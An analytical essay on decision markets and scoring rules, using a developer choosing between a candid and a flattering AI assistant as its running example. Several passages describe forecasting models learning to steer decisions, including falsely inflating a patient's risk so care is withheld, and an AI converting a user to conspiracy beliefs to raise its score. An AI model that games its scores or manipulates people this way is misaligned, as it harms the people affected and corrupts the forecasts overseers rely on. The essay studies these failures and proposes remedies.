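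The last two rows of the table are counterexamples to the critics' conclusion that no payment structure can both reward knowledge of causes and let anyone act on that knowledge. The critics object to settling only random cases because they think traders will take into account how prices influence the decision. But the organizer refunds traders whenever prices influence the decision, so someone whose only interest is the bet has no reason to consider that influence. The objection does hold for people who gain or lose from the decision itself, but they are a separate problem.

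Inverse-probability payments also correct the prices of the two assistants, even if the developer keeps its survey private. The developer draws the candid assistant with probability 0.90 when the public is trusting and 0.10 when the public is wary. If it divides each payment by the probability it used, the market gives the correct prices of 0.60 and 0.65. A developer that simply decides after reading the survey has no probability to divide by, so it must turn its judgment into explicit probabilities and then draw at random.

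Hanson prefers to randomize by rejecting changes, because declining a change that looks good usually does less harm than making one that looks bad. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept. Hanson expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but acknowledges that estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

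This makes no difference in the coin example. If the proposed change is to flip B, the organizer accepts it only after learning that B always lands heads, and sometimes rejects it even then. Bets on B therefore never stand if B always lands tails, so the break-even price is still one dollar.

It also doesn't automatically correct the estimates for the status quo. Suppose users already have the accommodating assistant, and the developer switches to the candid one whenever the public is trusting, except in a random 5% of those cases. The developer now keeps the accommodating assistant mostly for wary publics and occasionally for trusting ones. Its price rises from 0.45 to 0.47, but the effect of keeping it is 0.65.

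A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself. They would, and this makes the proposal more useful. If bets on the accommodating assistant stand only when the developer has randomly rejected a switch it was about to make, their correct price is 0.85. The candid assistant's price is 0.80, so the developer can see that switching does harm when the public is trusting. This comparison is fair, but it covers only the circumstances in which the developer would switch. It doesn't show what the candid assistant would do with a wary public, since the developer never tries that. Hanson had also described a complete version, in which a decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, tosses a coin to make the choice. The decision maker looks only at prices conditional on rolling that double one.

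### When few bets settle

Settling only a few random cases removes the bias but also most of the reward for correcting prices. Suppose the developer tosses a coin between the assistants in 1% of its decisions and refunds all bets in the other 99%. A bet on a given assistant then stands one time in 200. Ines finds endorsement contracts at 60 cents that she thinks are worth 70, and spends 1,000 dollars on them. If the bet were certain to stand, she would expect to make 167 dollars. As it is, she expects to make 83 cents. If the market stays open for a month, she could earn more than three dollars by leaving the money in a savings account at 4%.

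The developer can multiply the payments by 200 to restore the reward, but traders could then lose the large amounts described earlier. One remedy proposed in online discussions is a claim that pays a dollar only if the draw makes the bets stand. Such a claim should cost about half a cent, and a trader could post it as security instead of a full dollar. Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts have a similar effect.

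Someone with many decisions to make can also let traders use the same money several times. Dynomight suggests that a wealthy funder collect proposals for a hundred expensive randomized trials and open a market on the result of each. The funder would pay for five trials chosen at random, settle their markets, and refund the bets in the others. It could then use the remaining forecasts to choose more trials to fund. If exactly one market in a group will settle, a single deposit can cover bets in all of them.

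Rare settlement is more dangerous when some traders care about the decision. Suppose a contractor receives a bonus if the developer releases the accommodating assistant. The developer refunds all bets 99% of the time, and in those cases it adopts the assistant with the higher price 80% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, it tosses a coin to choose. By keeping the accommodating assistant's price higher, the contractor has a 0.99 × 0.80 = 79.2% chance of getting the bonus through the market's influence. Its bets stand only if the coin toss selects the accommodating assistant, which happens 0.5% of the time. Even if it would then lose its whole stake, it could bet up to 0.792 / 0.005, or nearly 160, times the bonus before expecting an overall loss. An honest trader with the same amount of money has little reason to bet against it.

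This calculation is the strongest point that the critics who proposed the bronze bull make against settling only random cases. But it assumes that the developer leaves the payments unchanged. If the developer multiplies them by 200, the contractor's average loss equals its whole original stake, and manipulation is worthwhile only up to 0.79 times the bonus. The contractor's losses also go to the people who bet against it, so honest traders now have a reason to oppose it. The contractor can still manipulate the market, at a cost that depends on how much it wants the decision and how much money its opponents can find.

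Opponents of a proposal may not be able to sell enough tokens to stop a manipulator, even when every bet on an approved option stands. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a consultant who asks the token holders' organization for a million dollars for useless work. Approval would lower a token's value from 1.00 to 0.98 dollars, and the consultant has to hold the price conditional on approval at 1.02, losing four cents on every token bought. If other people sell ten million tokens at that price, the consultant loses 400,000 dollars to gain a million. The scheme becomes unprofitable only if they sell more than 25 million. Many holders would rather keep their tokens than sell, even if they think the proposal is slightly harmful.

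A commenter on the post replied that decision selection bias gives some protection here. If such a proposal passed, holders would learn that their organization was easy to rob, and would value it perhaps 5 to 10% less rather than 1 or 2% less. Expecting this, they would sell more readily in the market conditional on approval, which would make the consultant's scheme more expensive. The post's author agreed, but pointed out that randomizing the decision to remove the bias would also weaken this protection.

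Better causal estimates do not protect the developer from threats. Suppose a group of users announces that it will campaign against the developer's products unless the developer adopts the accommodating assistant. If people believe the threat, the candid assistant's chance of endorsement does fall, and an accurate causal forecast will reflect this. A developer that always follows the forecasts therefore rewards the group for making the threat. The post on gatekeepers recommends that reviewers reject options that come with threats before trading begins, but concedes that these reviewers could also block good options and approve their own.

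## Getting honest advice without randomizing the choice

The full-support theorem shows that a developer can't meet three requirements at once: always adopting the top-rated assistant, paying each forecaster separately according to the panel's verdict, and making honesty strictly best for every forecast. A developer that refuses to release the weaker assistant at random can relax one of the other two requirements. It can ask only which assistant is better, score forecasters against one another, or score them on something it observes for both assistants.

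### Paying an adviser in shares

Suppose the developer asks Ines for a recommendation, promises to follow it, and gives her 10,000 contracts that each pay one dollar if the panel endorses the released assistant. She thinks the panel would endorse the accommodating assistant with probability 0.80 and the candid one with probability 0.70. She expects 8,000 dollars from recommending the first and 7,000 from recommending the second, so she recommends the one she thinks is more likely to be endorsed. Chen and colleagues suggest the same arrangement in their example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy, where the company offers one expert a percentage of the profit and does what the expert advises.

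With the gift, the developer gets the right assistant but no forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, call such contracts shares in the project and show that the developer can also learn their value by selling them at a price that rises as the adviser buys more. If the price rises evenly from almost nothing for the first share to one dollar for the 20,000th, Ines buys until the next share costs what she thinks it is worth.

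| Ines recommends | Shares she buys | Cost | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating (0.80) | 16,000 | $6,400 | $12,800 | $6,400 |
| Candid (0.70) | 14,000 | $4,900 | $9,800 | $4,900 |

She still earns more by recommending the better assistant, and the developer can work out her forecast from her purchase, since 16,000 is 80% of 20,000. The price list has to be the same for both assistants, or she might recommend the one with the cheaper shares. Othman and Sandholm's quadratic rule with a fine for rejection gives the same payments at a stake of 10,000 dollars. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from degenerate cases, every formula that makes an honest recommendation the most profitable one amounts to giving the adviser shares, selling them to her on such a price list, or both.

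### Why the adviser reveals only an expected value

A yes/no verdict involves a single unknown probability. If the panel instead awards a grade from 0 for strong rejection to 3 for strong endorsement, the developer might want to pay the adviser for an accurate forecast of all four probabilities. With several possible outcomes, Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the quadratic rule pays twice the probability the adviser gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. In their example, the best option is equally likely to lead to any outcome, and a bad option is certain to lead to one bad outcome. Applied here, the best option could be the candid assistant and the bad option a shameless flatterer.

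| | Chance of each grade (0, 1, 2, 3) | Average grade | Expected accuracy score | Expected value of one share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.5 | 0.25 | $1.50 |
| Flatterer | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1.00 | $0 |

An adviser who is paid the accuracy score earns four times as much by recommending the flatterer, which everyone will reject, as by recommending the candid assistant. With ten grades, the ratio rises to ten, because the candid assistant's score falls to 0.10 while the flatterer's stays at 1.

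No other payment formula fixes this. An honest adviser must expect the same payment for any two options with the same average grade. If one of them paid more, a slightly worse version of it would also pay more than the other, and the adviser would recommend the worse option. The most an adviser can expect to earn therefore depends only on the average grade, not on how the grades are spread around it. The expected payment for any one report is linear in the true probabilities. It never exceeds this maximum, and it equals the maximum when the report is true. If the report gives every possible grade some chance, linearity then forces its expected payment to equal the maximum for every distribution with the same average. An adviser who gets the average right but misstates the spread therefore loses nothing, at least if the false report meets that condition.

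This matters for a developer that serves a divided public. An assistant that half the public loves and half detests can have the same average approval as one that everybody finds tolerable, and an adviser who holds shares has no reason to tell the developer which is which. The developer could define a share's payout so that it falls as opinion becomes more divided, but it would have to decide by how much before hearing any advice.

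Chen and colleagues found that a payment formula can elicit the developer's preferred option if and only if some convex function, with a tangent plane at every point, ranks outcome distributions in the developer's order. Convexity implies that a lottery between two prospects never ranks above the better of the two. A developer that maximizes an expected value meets this condition, but one that cares about fairness may not. Suppose only one of two communities can have an assistant it endorses. The developer might be indifferent between the communities yet prefer a coin toss to choosing either one. No payment formula can give an adviser a reason to prefer the coin toss, because on average the toss earns the adviser no more than the better-paid of the two certain choices.

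If the function is strictly convex, the adviser also does best by reporting an honest forecast for the recommended option. For a yes/no verdict, the square of the chance of endorsement is strictly convex and ranks the assistants in the same order as the chance itself, so Ines's purchases reveal her forecast.

### Several advisers and the ban on short-selling

In an ordinary market, a trader who thinks a price is too high can sell, and profits if the event does not happen. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a developer paying several advisers for a decision must forbid this. As long as the other reports leave open every possibility about what Ines might know, her payment must be one of the share schemes, and she can never hold a negative number of shares. A trader who had sold 1,000 endorsement contracts would save 1,000 dollars if the panel said no, so they would want the developer to adopt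 the worst assistant they could persuade it to choose.

The developer also can no longer pay people according to how much they correct the forecasts, as a market would. Suppose everyone thinks the accommodating assistant has a 0.80 chance of endorsement and the candid one 0.60. Marek investigates, finds nothing new, recommends the accommodating assistant and expects to earn 6,400 dollars. Suppose instead that Ines discovers the chances are really 0.30 for the accommodating assistant and 0.80 for the candid one. Her advice raises the chance of endorsement by 50 percentage points, but she also expects 6,400 dollars, because her payment depends only on the value of what she recommends. Oesterheld and Conitzer see one way to pay Ines more, which is to estimate in advance how much each person's information is likely to be worth and offer shares accordingly.

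They also describe an exception, in which one adviser's recommendation alone determines the choice. The developer can then safely pay a second adviser for accuracy about the recommended option. For example, Ines could hold shares and recommend an assistant, and once her choice was final, Marek could forecast all four grades for it under the quadratic rule. He could no longer influence which assistant was chosen, so he would have no reason to favour a predictable one. But anything he knew about which assistant to choose would go unused.

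### An adviser who profits from endorsement

Ines holds 16,000 shares, so she gains 160 dollars for every percentage point increase in the chance of endorsement, whatever causes it. She could raise that chance by recommending the assistant that people would approve of for good reasons, but also by recommending one that gradually lowers its users' standards or flatters the people who will sit on the panel. After the release, she could lobby over the wording of the panel's question. And if she suspected that the panel would endorse the accommodating assistant for bad reasons, she would have a financial reason to keep quiet.

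Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects to paying advisers in shares partly because the method can fail when an outcome changes what the decision maker values or how well they can report it. The method also requires the developer to put a value on every outcome beforehand. This is easy with a yes/no vote, but the vote is only a proxy for considered approval, and shares reward advisers for anything that makes a yes vote more likely.

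### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own method pays for accuracy and still lets the developer take the best option every time. Ines and Marek each submit a sealed forecast for both assistants. For each assistant the developer considers only the more favourable of the two forecasts, and it adopts the assistant with the highest. After the verdict, each forecaster receives their own score minus the other's. If the adopted assistant's true chance of endorsement is q, Ines reported p and Marek reported r, then under the quadratic rule

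Ines's expected payment = (r − q)² − (p − q)²,

and Marek expects the same amount with the opposite sign. Economists call this a zero-sum competition.

A single forecaster preferred the assistant whose verdict was easier to predict. In the competition, a predictable verdict raises both forecasters' scores equally. If both are honest, each expects 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 dollars when the developer adopts a flatterer with a 5% chance of endorsement, and 0.76 − 0.76 = 0 dollars when it adopts a candid assistant with a 60% chance. Neither therefore gains from influencing the choice.

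Hudson proved that if the forecasters all know the true chances, then in every equilibrium the developer adopts its most preferred option and every forecast for that option is correct. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can profit by changing only their own. For example, if the true chances are 0.70 for the candid assistant and 0.80 for the accommodating one, and the developer prefers the higher chance, it adopts the accommodating assistant and every forecaster reports 0.80 for it.

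1. Either forecaster could copy the other's report and be sure of getting zero. Since the payments add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
2. Suppose Ines puts the candid assistant at 0.85 and the developer adopts it. If Marek reports the true 0.70, the developer still adopts it, because it considers only the higher forecast. Marek then expects 0.15² = 0.0225 dollars per dollar of stake, so these reports are not an equilibrium.
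3. Suppose instead that both put the accommodating assistant at 0.65, so that the candid one wins at 0.70. Either of them can report the true 0.80, which gets the accommodating assistant adopted, and again expect 0.0225.

A subsidized decision market lacks this protection. When Ines pushed the candid assistant's price up from 0.20 to 0.81, she profited from the developer's opening price, and no rival lost money by leaving it uncorrected. To keep the competition zero-sum, the developer can pay forecasters a fixed fee for taking part, but nothing that depends on which assistant wins. Hudson also proved that no other type of symmetric formula gives this guarantee for every consistent ranking of outcomes, and concluded that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

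The forecast for the losing assistant still earns nothing, but a rival can exploit a large error in it. If Ines puts the candid assistant at 0.50 when its chance is 0.70, Marek can claim 0.81, get it adopted, and expect 0.20² − 0.11² = 0.0279. Under the quadratic rule, this threat limits the error on a losing option to the distance between its true chance and the winner's, which is ten points here. The threat doesn't keep forecasts honest about a flatterer with a 5% chance, since any number from zero to 0.80 is safe. A developer that wants honest forecasts for more options can randomize among those it is willing to adopt. Unlike the inverse-probability payment, the competition then rewards honesty about those options without the risk of adopting an unacceptable one.

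When two forecasters disagree, a developer that maximizes expected value can average their forecasts instead of considering only the favourable one. With three forecasters, averaging can leave a shared mistake uncorrected. Suppose all three wrongly put the accommodating assistant at 0.10 and put the candid one at its true value of 0.70. One forecaster trying to fix the error can raise the first average to at most 0.40 and lower the second to no less than 0.47. The developer would still choose the candid assistant, so no forecaster can profit by correcting the mistake alone.

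The method also works for long lists. The developer can split its options in half, ask what verdict would follow from choosing within each half, keep the better half and repeat. A thousand written specifications would take about ten rounds.

### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. When they don't, the incentive to steer the choice returns. Suppose Ines and Marek both know that the accommodating assistant's chance is 0.80, but only Ines knows that the candid one's is 0.70, and Marek's honest guess is 0.50. Ines can claim 0.81 for the candid assistant, get the worse assistant adopted, and expect the same 0.0279 that Marek earned above by punishing a lie, because the formula rewards her the same way whether her rival is lying or poorly informed.

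Marek might raise his forecast to protect himself, reasoning that the candid assistant will win only if Ines has rated it highly. But he would then be forecasting its chance of endorsement given that the developer adopts it, so decision selection bias would return. Hudson lists unequal information as a problem for future work. It is a serious limitation, because people usually set up markets to combine what different people know.

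Forecasters must not see each other's reports before they submit their own. Otherwise, Marek could copy Ines and collect the fixed fee without doing any research. Two forecasters who collude can't take extra money from the developer, because their combined winnings are always zero. But if both have other reasons to want the accommodating assistant released, they can submit identical false forecasts without losing money, though each must trust the other not to profit by secretly breaking the agreement. With separate quadratic scores, misstating the adopted assistant's chance by 0.20 would cost each of them 0.04 dollars per dollar of stake. In a group of three, two partners could make money by steering the choice towards the option the third understands least.

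### What an incentive means for a trained model

Hudson designed the competition for AI forecasters, and two copies of one model come closer to having equal knowledge than two people do. A language model isn't paid, but training makes outputs like those that scored well more likely. In this sense, a model has an incentive to misreport if misreporting scores better in training, whether or not it wants a payment.

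Developers can train forecasting models on questions that have already resolved. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a system trained this way with a strictly proper score. The system maximizes its expected score by finding all the available information and reporting the probability it supports. It can't raise its score by steering the decision, because its forecasts can't change what people already chose or what happened next. But the records cover only the options that somebody adopted. A model trained on them learns how people judged assistants under the conditions in which developers released them, so even its honest forecasts can inherit decision selection bias.

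The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) also describes FutureWorld, a system that forecasts open questions and is rewarded after they resolve. This kind of training rewards steering outcomes only if somebody acts on the forecasts. Suppose a developer adopts whichever assistant the model rates highest, then rewards the model for the accuracy of its forecast about that assistant. Forecasts that lead the developer to release the flattering assistant will score higher on average than honest ones, so training will make them more common. The training algorithm doesn't have to represent how forecasts influence the developer, because the rewards already reflect that influence.

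A forecast is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% will be much too high because the patient then gets extra care, and a lower forecast will be too low because the patient doesn't. If training ignores this effect, the model's forecasts will swing back and forth across the threshold. A model that took its own influence into account would predict exactly 70%, the most accurate forecast available, and the patients would not get the extra care. Asking a single model for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't solve the problem. The model scores best by correctly predicting 90% without extra care and falsely predicting an even higher risk with it,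 so that the hospital withholds the care, because a death rate of 90% is easier to predict than one of 20%.

A forecast that comes true even after people react to it, when one exists, is called a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, find that training that ignores a forecast's effect on the outcome leads to such forecasts. They are accurate, but the outcome they bring about may not be good.

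A model that learned only from past data might still steer decisions once people rely on it. Hudson suggests that it might have learned to search for forecasts that score well, and might keep doing so when its forecasts have influence. Selection among models could have the same effect. If a developer keeps whichever model has the best record on decisions that the models influenced, the developer will tend to keep one that steers, even if no model was trained to do so.

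To test the competition, Hudson trained small neural networks to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated decision maker favoured actions with better forecasts, and the training deliberately let the networks improve their scores by influencing its choice. Networks trained without competition became the most accurate about the action the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained against a rival kept getting more accurate about every action, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

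In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed this behavior faster than ending the reward for it. The results show that the method can work in training, but the simulated decision maker gave every action some chance of being chosen, so the main experiments did not test a decision maker that always picks the action with the best forecast.

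Even a good scoring rule determines only which report is ideal. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that strictly proper rules with the same ideal report can send different signals to a model that learns from limited examples. Rewarding a model for anything besides accuracy changes which report is ideal. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that rate their own confidence and may act without permission when the rating is high enough.

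Telling an already trained model about the payment is a poor substitute for training it on that payment. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured how strongly incentives changed the behaviour of leading language models. The average effect was 0.25 and 0.18 in two tasks where the incentive changed the payoffs, and between 0.01 and 0.08 in four where the prompt only restated a goal the model already had. A developer that tells a model it is in a zero-sum competition should therefore not expect the model to behave as the theorem describes.

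### Forecasting a stand-in

The third approach is to pay forecasters for predicting something the developer will observe whichever assistant it adopts. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) call the thing being predicted a proxy and propose three ways to obtain one.

- The developer has its own private evidence about how an assistant would do. Forecasters predict that evidence under a market scoring rule.
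- If the developer has no evidence, it gives one adviser a share of the result in return for the adviser's evidence, and the other forecasters predict that.
- The developer asks two people for their evidence and rewards them for agreeing, with a penalty based on earlier tasks for agreeing blindly. It then uses one of their answers as the stand-in. This version doesn't require anybody to wait for the panel's verdict.

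The choice no longer affects anyone's payment, so the developer can combine the final forecasts with the stand-in and adopt the better assistant every time. In Wang and Pfeiffer's model, the developer's evidence concerns only one of the options, which is enough if forecasters don't know and can't influence which option that is. The second and third methods also require that the people who supply the evidence do not collude with the forecasters. The third further requires that the two suppliers do not collude with each other.

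In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the evidence is a single "yes" or "no". It is "yes" two thirds of the time for an option that would succeed and one third of the time for one that would fail. A forecaster who thinks an assistant has probability q of being endorsed should therefore predict a "yes" with probability 1/3 + q/3. This gives 0.60 for the accommodating assistant, whose q is 0.80, and 0.53 for the candid one, whose q is 0.60. The developer can recover q from the prediction by reversing the calculation.

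Noise in the evidence shrinks the rewards. Correcting a forecast of endorsement by 0.10 moves the forecast of the stand-in by only 0.033, so the correction earns a ninth as much, or 11 dollars instead of 100 on a stake of 10,000. The developer can restore the incentive by multiplying the stakes by nine, which is less than the twenty that a 5% chance of release requires. The developer also never has to release the weaker assistant.

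The simulated forecasters and the program that made the choice both learned by trial and error over many rounds. Wang and Pfeiffer report that together these programs performed about as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's evidence. But the method assumes that each person's evidence is independent of the others' once we know how the option would turn out.

### Which stand-ins exist for considered endorsement

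The easiest stand-in to obtain is the vote of a panel that reads a written specification of each assistant, hears arguments for a weekend and votes on both. This would work even for alignment targets that nobody has built yet, but the panel would be judging a description. People may admire candour in a document but dislike it when an assistant criticises their work.

The developer could get closer to users' experience by giving each assistant to a small group for two weeks and asking forecasters to predict the groups' verdicts. Suppose the trial group has a 0.50 chance of approving the candid assistant and a 0.75 chance of approving the accommodating one, perhaps because people enjoy flattery. Suppose also that after a year of use and deliberation, a panel would have a 0.70 chance of endorsing the candid assistant and a 0.55 chance of endorsing the accommodating one. Perfect forecasts of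 the trial would then favour the accommodating assistant, even though the panel is more likely to endorse the candid one. If Ines knows from earlier research that users come to value candour only after several months, she can't earn anything from that knowledge, because it doesn't help her predict verdicts after two weeks.

In principle the developer can correct for this by learning how trial results relate to later verdicts. Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated decision maker learned such a relationship by seeing how its chosen option turned out in each round. A company that releases many similar products might do the same, although it would see later verdicts only on the products it released. A developer that chooses only once what an AI should serve would have to assume the relationship. It would also face the risk that forecasters and trial users share the same first impressions, because the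 best forecast of the trial includes those impressions even if they have nothing to do with what people would conclude after a year.

Leike's proposal to simulate citizens' deliberations with a language model would produce a verdict on any number of options. But forecasters with access to the same model could run it and report the answer, and the developer would then learn nothing from their forecasts that it could not have found out itself.

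A better-informed forecaster can also serve as the stand-in. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for questions whose answers nobody will observe. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If that is 5%, it collects twenty forecasts on average. The market pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and pays everyone else according to whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one. The final forecaster has seen all the earlier reports and has some private evidence too, so the final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth.

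Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium if there are enough forecasters, they start from the same beliefs, and their evidence is independent given the true answer. Forecasters could also all report the same number regardless of their evidence, but they would then earn nothing. A developer could run one such market for each assistant and ask what the panel would decide if the developer released that assistant whatever the circumstances. That wording keeps decision selection bias out of the question. But the payments don't depend on the panel's verdict, so if all the forecasters wrongly believe that people come to resent candour, the market will pay them for saying so.

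### Forecasters with a hidden stake

Stand-ins remove the incentive to steer the choice for a payment, but they don't affect forecasters who care about the choice itself. Boutilier's compensation rule deals with cases where the developer knows the size of a forecaster's stake. In *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, Cowgill (2026) studies cases where the developer doesn't know it, assuming that the event being forecast is observed whichever option wins, as a good stand-in would be. If an adviser could have either of two different stakes whatever their belief, then no payment formula under which the adviser reports only a belief can both make honesty optimal for everyone and let the forecast affect the decision.

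Suppose one employee would gain 500 dollars from the release of the accommodating assistant and another would gain 600. The developer can't tell which of them it is dealing with, and either might hold any belief about the stand-in. For an honest forecaster, a slight change in belief changes total expected earnings by an amount that depends only on the gap between the two possible payments for that report. The gap is the same for both employees, so their total expected earnings change by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. That difference is 100 dollars times the probability that the developer releases the accommodating assistant, so the probability can't vary with the forecast.

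The argument holds even if the stakes differ by only one dollar. It is consistent with Boutilier's limits on misstatements because Cowgill requires exact honesty. To solve the problem, Cowgill asks advisers for their stake as well as their belief and bases the payments on both, which can cost the developer extra. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* also collects both, from people who vote on a project and forecast its effects, but it still chooses the project at random, with odds that depend on the votes and forecasts.

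## When the chosen option changes the people who judge it

The developer's choice between the candid and the accommodating assistant affects both what the panel judges and the standards it judges by. The panel votes after a year of use, and people who have spent that year hearing about their mistakes may have different standards from people who have spent it hearing that their plans are sound. The developer therefore has no fixed measure for comparing the two assistants, whereas a company choosing between solar and wind energy counts its profit in the same dollars either way.

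### Two options and two kinds of judge

Write E(option, history) for the share of people who would endorse an option after careful thought, given the assistant they have lived with. Suppose the four values are these:

| | Endorse the candid assistant | Endorse the accommodating assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who lived with the candid assistant | 70% | 30% |
| People who lived with the accommodating assistant | 40% | 85% |

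Suppose also that the developer has solved every problem discussed so far. It assigns people to the two assistants at random, forecasters have every reason to be honest, and their forecasts are perfect. After a year, each group votes on the assistant it used. The accommodating assistant gets 85% approval and the other gets 70%, so the developer releases the accommodating one.

This is not decision selection bias. Random assignment has removed any confounder, and releasing the accommodating assistant really would lead 85% of people to endorse it. The trouble is that the two figures come from different judges. We can split the fifteen-point lead into two steps:

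85 − 70 = (30 − 70) + (85 − 30) = −40 + 55.

Among people who have lived with the candid assistant, the accommodating one does 40 points worse. A year of living with the accommodating assistant then adds 55 points to its score. We can also take the steps in the other order:

85 − 70 = (40 − 70) + (85 − 40) = −30 + 45.

The candid assistant now scores 30 points lower with the new judges than with the original ones. The original judges rate the accommodating assistant 40 points below the candid one, while the new judges rate it 45 points above.

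The trial doesn't reveal this disagreement, because each group votes only on its own assistant. The trial would produce the same two votes even if 80% of the candid group endorsed the accommodating assistant and 60% of the accommodating group endorsed the candid one. Both groups would then favour the accommodating assistant, and the developer would have no dilemma.

### Adaptive preferences and transformative experience

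In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people adjust them to what they can get. He asks why a society should choose by satisfying people's wants if the available options have already shaped those wants. The fox doesn't think he loses anything when somebody keeps him from the grapes, but only because he had already given up on them.

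Elster argues that people with infinitely adaptive preferences would be satisfied whatever we did. In a decision market on their endorsement, every forecast would rise to 100%, and the prices would give the developer no reason to choose one option over another. Milder adaptation raises the score of whatever the developer releases. It changes the ranking only if people adapt more readily to one option than to another, which seems likely when one option flatters them.

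The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied experiences that change people more deeply than the fox's disappointment does. In a symposium on the book *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2019) imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. A friend explains that nobody can know what it is like without becoming one, so the chooser wonders how far to trust testimony when the decision is irreversible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives the more ordinary example of falling in love, which can teach people something new and change their preferences and plans.

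A market avoids part of Paul's problem because forecasters don't need to know what a year with the candid assistant feels like. They only have to predict how a panel will vote, and earlier users' votes are good evidence for that. But an accurate prediction doesn't settle whether the developer should defer to the vote. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that for some life-changing choices, asking whether people are better off by their own lights gives no unique answer, because they might be happy either way. In the example, too, most people would endorse whichever assistant they got. Paul and Sunstein think considerations of welfare may settle such cases.

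### Whose judgement should count

One candidate is the judgement of people who have used neither assistant. Suppose they read a description of each, and 60% endorse the candid one and 45% endorse the accommodating one. The developer can observe both figures before it chooses, and neither assistant has influenced these judges. But they know the least about the assistants, and following their judgement can prevent people from getting the experience that would correct it.

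Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this difficulty for AI systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. They model a person as having a different reward function, or way of scoring what the AI does, in each state of mind, and compare eight ways of deciding which scores should count. If only the initial scores count, a therapy chatbot may keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that a patient endorsed at the start but would later have questioned. This standard also doesn't guarantee that people keep their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

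The developer's panel uses the opposite standard, the judgement of people after adoption. They know the adopted assistant best and have to live with it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) explains that a nudge passes if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational biases.

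In Pettigrew's counterexample, a person prefers to stay childless, but the government nudges them into adopting a child. The new parent forms a strong bond with the child and is then glad of the nudge. More reflection would not change this verdict, because the parent isn't making a mistake. Reflection can correct errors and hasty reactions, but it doesn't restore a person's earlier values.

Carroll and colleagues give a less benign example. An AI system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the total of Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him leaves the total unchanged after two rounds and raises it from the third round on. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him raises the score after a single round. Carroll and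 colleagues therefore call the final-judgement standard a "carte blanche" for influence. The panel's vote after a year is a final judgement of this kind.

The developer could instead show each group in the trial a demonstration of the assistant it hasn't used, then ask it about both. This takes little effort and fills in the whole table, but each group in the example then picks the assistant it has used. The comparison is also uneven, because people would be comparing a year's use with a demonstration. If everyone used each assistant for six months, they would all know both. But some would have started with the candid assistant and others with the accommodating one, and those two groups might disagree as well.

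A stricter standard is for the developer to adopt only an assistant that every group endorses. An assistant then can't win by converting its own users, because people with other histories can still reject it. In the example, neither assistant passes. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which an AI may act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, and a developer that must release one of two assistants doesn't have that option. It could choose the assistant with the higher endorsement from its harshest group, which favours the candid one by 40% to 30%. But then a group that objects to nearly everything could determine the choice.

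Pettigrew shows that even complete agreement between a person's earlier and later judgments can mislead. In another example, a childless person values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. After adopting, the person would value the two lives at 12 and 8. The person ranks parenthood higher both before and after adopting, yet goes from a life valued at 120 to one valued at 12. Pettigrew thinks it would be better to stay childless and live with a slight regret.

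The solution comes from Pettigrew's earlier book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and takes a weighted average of their values. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, becoming a parent is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, which is less than 120. If we treat the percentages for the two assistants as measures of value, which is a stretch, the same weights give

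- candid: 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 70 = 62.5,
- accommodating: 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 85 = 55.

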